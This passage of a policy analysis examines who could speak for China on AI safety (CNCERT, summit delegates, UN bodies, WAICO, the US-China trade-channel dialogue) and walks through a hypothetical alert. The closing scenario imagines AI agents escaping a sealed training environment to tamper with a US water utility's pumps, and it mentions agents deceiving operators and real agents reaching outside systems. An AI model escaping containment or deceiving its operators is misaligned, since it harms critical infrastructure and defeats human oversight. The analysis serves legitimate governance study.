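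Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have also proposed a Chinese body to develop such methods. Their permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. It would unify how China assesses open models and sort them into three tiers by how capable they are and how far they could spread. Because the proposal deals with dangerous capabilities and hidden backdoors, it offers a way to start safety work outside the content system. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the proposal does not give the centre power to demand unreleased models.

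Sharing test methods cannot fully replace sharing results. A developer can train its model on a published test and make the score meaningless. And a British scientist who knows exactly how a Chinese body tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks still does not know whether the newest Chinese model has that ability. The two sides could avoid the first problem by sharing the software and grading rules but keeping the tasks secret.

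A Chinese centre and the British institute could begin by testing the same ability in a model whose weights are already public, then comparing their scores and methods. This would reveal no unreleased model, and if the tests used invented computer networks and known software flaws, they would require no hospital data or undisclosed vulnerabilities. If one side found a success rate of 30% and the other 5%, they could investigate the difference. The results would be of little use for judging the next unreleased model, but both sides would learn how far to trust each other's numbers before they had to rely on them in an emergency.

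## Who would speak for China at summits, at the UN and to Washington

Before the British institute could compare test results with a Chinese centre, it would have to know which office in China to write to. This contact point would need an address that foreign governments know and staff monitor at all hours. It would also need authority to answer for the country, technical staff who understand the question, and a quick way to reach the people who can act on it.

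Designating an office for foreign governments to contact would be the easiest part. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. The two ministries had a line for such calls, but Beijing declined to use it and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The officials on the Chinese end presumably could not have taken the call without political permission.

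### How CNCERT deals with foreign response teams

China already has a working contact point for ordinary cyber incidents in CNCERT, the emergency response centre under the CAC. CNCERT is a full member of FIRST, the worldwide forum of incident response teams. It helped found APCERT, the equivalent forum for Asia and the Pacific, in 2003, and signed a memorandum with the Japanese and South Korean teams in 2011. It reports partnerships with more than 200 organisations in about 80 countries and territories.

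A typical case is small and technical. A bank in Japan finds a fake copy of its login page on a server in Guangdong. Japan's response team sends CNCERT the server's address, the time and a copy of the page, and CNCERT asks the hosting company to take the page down. Neither team has to identify the criminals or determine whether a government is behind them. The two teams agree on what counts as evidence, and APCERT's members practise together in an annual drill.

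The arrangement also survived the Party's 2018 reform plan, which moved CNCERT's parent body from MIIT to the CAC. Foreign teams could keep writing to the same people. A national safety body could therefore change hosts without losing its foreign contacts, as long as the address and the staff stayed the same.

CNCERT is much less useful when a foreign government suspects the Chinese state itself. It can't vouch for the Ministry of State Security, and it takes part in the political dispute over hacking. In December 2024 it publicly accused the United States of attacking two Chinese technology organisations to steal commercial secrets. An American official asking about a dangerous Chinese model might trust CNCERT's technical reply but would not accept its word that no Chinese agency was involved.

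CNCERT also has no experience of answering for AI laboratories. It can find a server and ask the owner to disconnect it, but explaining why an agent deceived its operators would require the developer's records and someone who can interpret them. A safety body could most easily borrow CNCERT's contact address and duty staff.

### A different delegate at each summit

The international AI summits give a rougher idea of who speaks for China, because Beijing has to choose a representative when the host invites it. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. He signed China up to the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI. China did not join the smaller group of governments that backed a statement on testing models the next day.

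China played a smaller part in the Seoul summit in May 2024. It did not take part in the leaders' online session. It sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the 27 countries and the European Union in adopting the ministers' statement. Zhipu AI, a private Chinese company, signed the safety commitments that developers made there.

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was China's official delegate to the Paris summit in February 2025, attending as Xi's special representative. Sheehan also names Zhang as the delegate. Accounts of the summit can be confusing because several well-known Chinese figures appeared there. Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA there, no longer held government office. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to.

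Sheehan suggests that China may have chosen Zhang, who oversees MIIT, because the summit's emphasis had shifted from extreme risks towards investment and industry. But he also reports that Chinese leaders thought they had been invited to Bletchley at the last minute, and to Paris early and at leader level. That difference alone could explain why China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and a vice premier to Paris.

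The Indian summit of February 2026 is poor evidence of Beijing's interest either way. It fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese offices are closed, so the holiday could explain a small or junior delegation.

| Meeting | Who led for China | Field the choice points to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, Ministry of Science and Technology | Science |
| Geneva talks with the United States, May 2024 | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Relations with Washington |
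| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Industry, and respect for the host |
| New York talks with the United States, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Trade |

China had four different leads at these meetings, and none came from the CAC, which runs the compulsory tests. Changing the delegate does little harm at a summit, where the delegate only has to give a speech and approve a text. It would do more harm in an emergency, when the caller needs to reach somebody who remembers the last conversation.

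The institutes' network would offer steadier contact, since the same technical staff meet repeatedly. China was not a founding member, and there is no sign that it has joined since. The network's new name refers to measurement instead of safety, which could make membership easier to justify in Beijing, because CAICT could take part without claiming to be a national safety institute. The existing members would still have to want China in the network, and one of them, the United States, has put a founding member of CnAISDA on its Entity List.

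### The foreign ministry and the United Nations

China would rather conduct global AI governance through the United Nations. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the new dialogue with Washington would be enough for the world, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The position suits China, which has wide support in the General Assembly. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored its resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities.

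The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military AI. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two members. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over American opposition. The two from China are Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business.

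Song and Wang can bring Chinese research into the panel's reports, and their colleagues can ask them how things work in China. But Song and Wang do not represent the government and cannot accept a warning on its behalf. The panel summarises published evidence, so it would not normally learn of an unreleased Chinese model with dangerous abilities.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is for governments, with companies and researchers also taking part. The Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A yearly meeting is useful for stating positions and learning other countries' concerns, but not for responding to an incident that happens between meetings.

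At the UN, China speaks through its diplomats. According to Sheehan, the foreign ministry has assigned its arms control department to coordinate AI policy within the ministry, and the department's head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. That official is the closest China has to a named AI envoy. Arms controllers know how to negotiate definitions, set up notifications between rivals and handle subjects that mix civilian and military uses.

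But the coordinator coordinates work only within the foreign ministry. The ministry can't give orders to its equals, such as the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC, and the head of one of its departments ranks well below a minister. The ministry also doesn't license models, employ testers or inspect companies. If the coordinator promised a foreign government that China would examine a model before release, the CAC or another ministry would have to agree to do it.

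The foreign ministry has one way around this problem, through the Party. Sheehan notes that the Central Foreign Affairs Commission was listed among the Chinese participants in the 2024 Geneva talks, and he would welcome more participation of this kind. The commission could pass a matter on to the leaders responsible for the CAC or the economic ministries, though this route suits decisions that allow time for deliberation better than urgent calls.

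### WAICO as a rival to CnAISDA

China has also created its own international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. China offered the city as its headquarters from the start and launched the organisation there a year later. Chinese officials described its purpose as practical cooperation, help for countries that are behind in AI, and closer alignment of national rules.

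Asia Times (2026) reports that in the week of the launch, at the World AI Conference on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South. A partnership with China is not the same as membership of WAICO, so this figure doesn't show how many members WAICO has.

WAICO, which has a headquarters and the premier's backing, will probably replace CnAISDA, which has neither, as China's representative in one part of its work abroad. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants training, computing power or a cheap model will find an organisation it can join and vote in much more useful than an association of eight research institutions. WAICO will also take up the time of the diplomats and scientists who would otherwise present CnAISDA at conferences.

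WAICO is much less suited to technical contact with other safety institutes. Its secretariat would work for all the member states, so it could not answer for a laboratory in Hangzhou. China would still need its own office to represent it inside WAICO. WAICO's mandate centres on cooperation and development, and doesn't include testing a Chinese company's unreleased model.

The events of that July week support this division. CnAISDA's workshop drew members of the British and American delegations, although WAICO was the larger attraction in the city. CnAISDA's own members are a bigger threat to it than WAICO is, because foreign testers who have met the members' teams once can write to them directly.

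### The talks with Washington, from Geneva to Manhattan

The United States is the country most likely to send China an urgent question about a model. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry's North America department, rather than its arms control department, led a Chinese delegation from six organisations. The National Security Council and the State Department took part for the United States, and Sheehan knows of only one other American agency that did, the Commerce Department.

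The channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the fact that generalists ran it and no institution with technical knowledge and authority had a stake in keeping it going. In Lima later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, Asia Society counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

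Talks resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported on 19 May that Guo Jiakun had confirmed that the two governments had decided to hold a dialogue. Washington issued no statement at the time, which Asia Society took as a sign that the two sides were not equally ready.

Both sides then gave the work to their trade negotiators, according to a Reuters report from May cited in a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The commentary describes this as a practical choice, because the trade teams met often and already had a stable channel. Sheehan had heard that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, helped to prepare the dialogue, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy.

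The first round took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said that export controls on chips, the topic Beijing has most wanted to discuss, were not on the agenda. Li called the talks "not bad", but China had not yet answered Bessent's proposal.

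None of the four named officials works on AI safety. Working-level teams continued into Monday and may have included technical experts. But four days later, the commerce ministry publicly described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May and was still answering questions about it in late September. A third government looking for someone to ask about the talks would have found two Chinese ministries speaking publicly about them.

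The agreement followed within the week, during Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments published separate texts, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In them, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

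Chinese and American officials could understand these terms differently. A Chinese official could read "AI incidents" to include a chatbot that spreads rumours about a bank, because Chinese emergency guidance counts that as an incident. An American official who has agreed to a channel for "super intelligence" would probably expect to hear about hacking agents and escaped models. Neither text contains a definition that would resolve the difference.

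The two countries have written a fuller agreement of this kind before. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi set up a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for requests that had run into difficulty. The agreement named the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security as the American co-chairs, and listed the Chinese participants as the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the internet regulator. The dialogue was also meant to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. Naming the offices let officials know where to send requests, but the dialogue still lapsed after 2017.

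### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed these subjects.

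A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel between the two governments, define a reportable incident or set out what should follow an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

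Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

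The next day, Bessent claimed a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks include the general point about human control but not the military commitment, so for now Bessent's statement is the only evidence for it.

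The meeting did not settle the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and calls its scope and operation unclear. This is weaker than their September agreement to establish a channel. The weaker wording may only reflect a journalist's caution, but it is consistent with the absence of any announcement about staff.

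It is not clear whether the separate AI round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's *United Daily News*, says the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. No other account gives that date, and EconoTimes wrote on the 17th that the governments had not announced a date. The two sides might have treated the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. If the round went ahead, He Lifeng and Bessent most probably led it, as they had in September.

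Unlike the foreign ministry's coordinator, He Lifeng is a vice premier and Politburo member who outranks every minister. He can also telephone Bessent, whom he knows from many rounds of trade talks. He doesn't oversee the CAC, which answers to Cai Qi, but a request from him would be hard to ignore. His authority and access make him the best contact Washington has had on AI.

The drawback is that the channel is tied to trade. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. If either side broke off the trade talks, the officials responsible for AI alerts would stop meeting just as mistrust was rising. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing to keep the channel open whatever happens to tariffs, and by staffing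 it with duty officers who do not work on tariffs.

Neither trade team has its own testers. Asia Society notes that the US Treasury is not traditionally a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. The new dialogue therefore separates authority from expertise, with two powerful men in charge and no laboratory named on either side.

### One alert to a Chinese laboratory and back

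Suppose an American water company finds that AI agents have been trying for three hours to change the settings of its pumps. Investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in eastern China. A Chinese developer is training the agents there on hacking tasks, and its engineers still believe the agents are confined to a sealed environment. OpenAI's agents got into outside systems in much the same way in 2026.

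US officials want to know whether this is an attack, whether anyone can stop it, and which other companies the agents have reached. It is 5 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, which in winter is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

| Step | Who could do it in China | Public owner for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree that the incident is serious enough for an alert | Nobody alone: both governments need the same threshold | None |
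| 2. Receive the alert | CNCERT, the foreign ministry or He Lifeng's staff | None |
| 3. Find the company behind the traffic | CNCERT and the data centre | CNCERT, as an ordinary cyber incident |
| 4. Make the company stop the agents | The police, through their powers over networks; the CAC has no filing to suspend | Partial |
| 5. Find out why the agents escaped | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another tester | None |
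| 6. Decide what Washington may know | Several ministries, the secrecy authorities and perhaps a senior leader | None |
| 7. Send the answer | Whoever received the alert | None |
| 8. Check that the agents have gone and warn other countries | CNCERT for the network; nobody for the model | Partial |

As Bessent described the channel, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In this case, the government whose model is involved does not know about the incident, so the targeted country has to make contact first. Governments must therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings. Before making contact, American officials also have to decide whether an attempt on one water company is serious enough, and waiting until they are sure would delay them by hours.

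The American side might send the alert to CNCERT, which would recognise a report of hostile traffic and know how to trace it. But CNCERT would see only a hacked network, and might treat the case as one of thousands that month. A diplomat at the foreign ministry would understand that the alert was urgent, but would have to find an engineer. He Lifeng's staff could get both bodies to act, if anyone was on duty early on a Saturday. The American side would be wise to try all three, but might then get three different answers.

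China could move fastest in stopping the agents. The developer can shut down its own training run within minutes of finding out. If it hesitates, the police can act against an intrusion from a Chinese network, and few companies would resist them. The agents would be much harder to stop if they were running on copies of a model whose weights were already public, perhaps on servers in several countries.

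The fifth step will probably take longest. The developer holds the records of the training run and strongly wants to avoid blame. An outside tester could check the developer's account, but no rule designates a tester or gives one the right to see the records. Until someone has checked that account, a Chinese official can honestly report only that the traffic has stopped.

Deciding what to say to Washington could delay even this short message. The developer's records may contain trade secrets, and the limits on sharing test results apply here too. A cautious official would ask the state security ministry, which, before agreeing to confirm anything, might want to know how the Americans had traced the traffic. No published procedure sets a deadline for these offices to agree. If Beijing had not replied by Saturday afternoon, many people in Washington would take its silence as an admission.

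Beijing could provide useful evidence without revealing secrets by announcing that it will stop the agents at 9.40 a.m. The water company could then check whether the traffic ended at that minute. If it did, the Americans would know that the people on the line had found the right system and could control it. This would answer the second of Washington's three questions within hours and give both sides a reason to keep talking about the other two. It would not prove that the escape was an accident, because the organisers of a deliberate attack could also switch it off on time.

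The steps that no one is responsible for require people more than legislation. A leader could tell CNCERT to keep a duty desk for AI alerts, name a tester to support it, and give the desk the telephone number of one official in He Lifeng's office who may approve a first reply. CNCERT is the obvious choice because foreign teams already know how to contact it. Its links to the CAC matter less here than in routine testing, since an alert about pumps contains little political material.

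Exchanging test messages would be the easiest way to check whether the American and Chinese governments have a working channel on AI safety. The operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so each side knew that somebody was at the other end. American and Chinese officials could start with one a month. Before they exchanged the first, each government would have to tell the other which office would read its messages.
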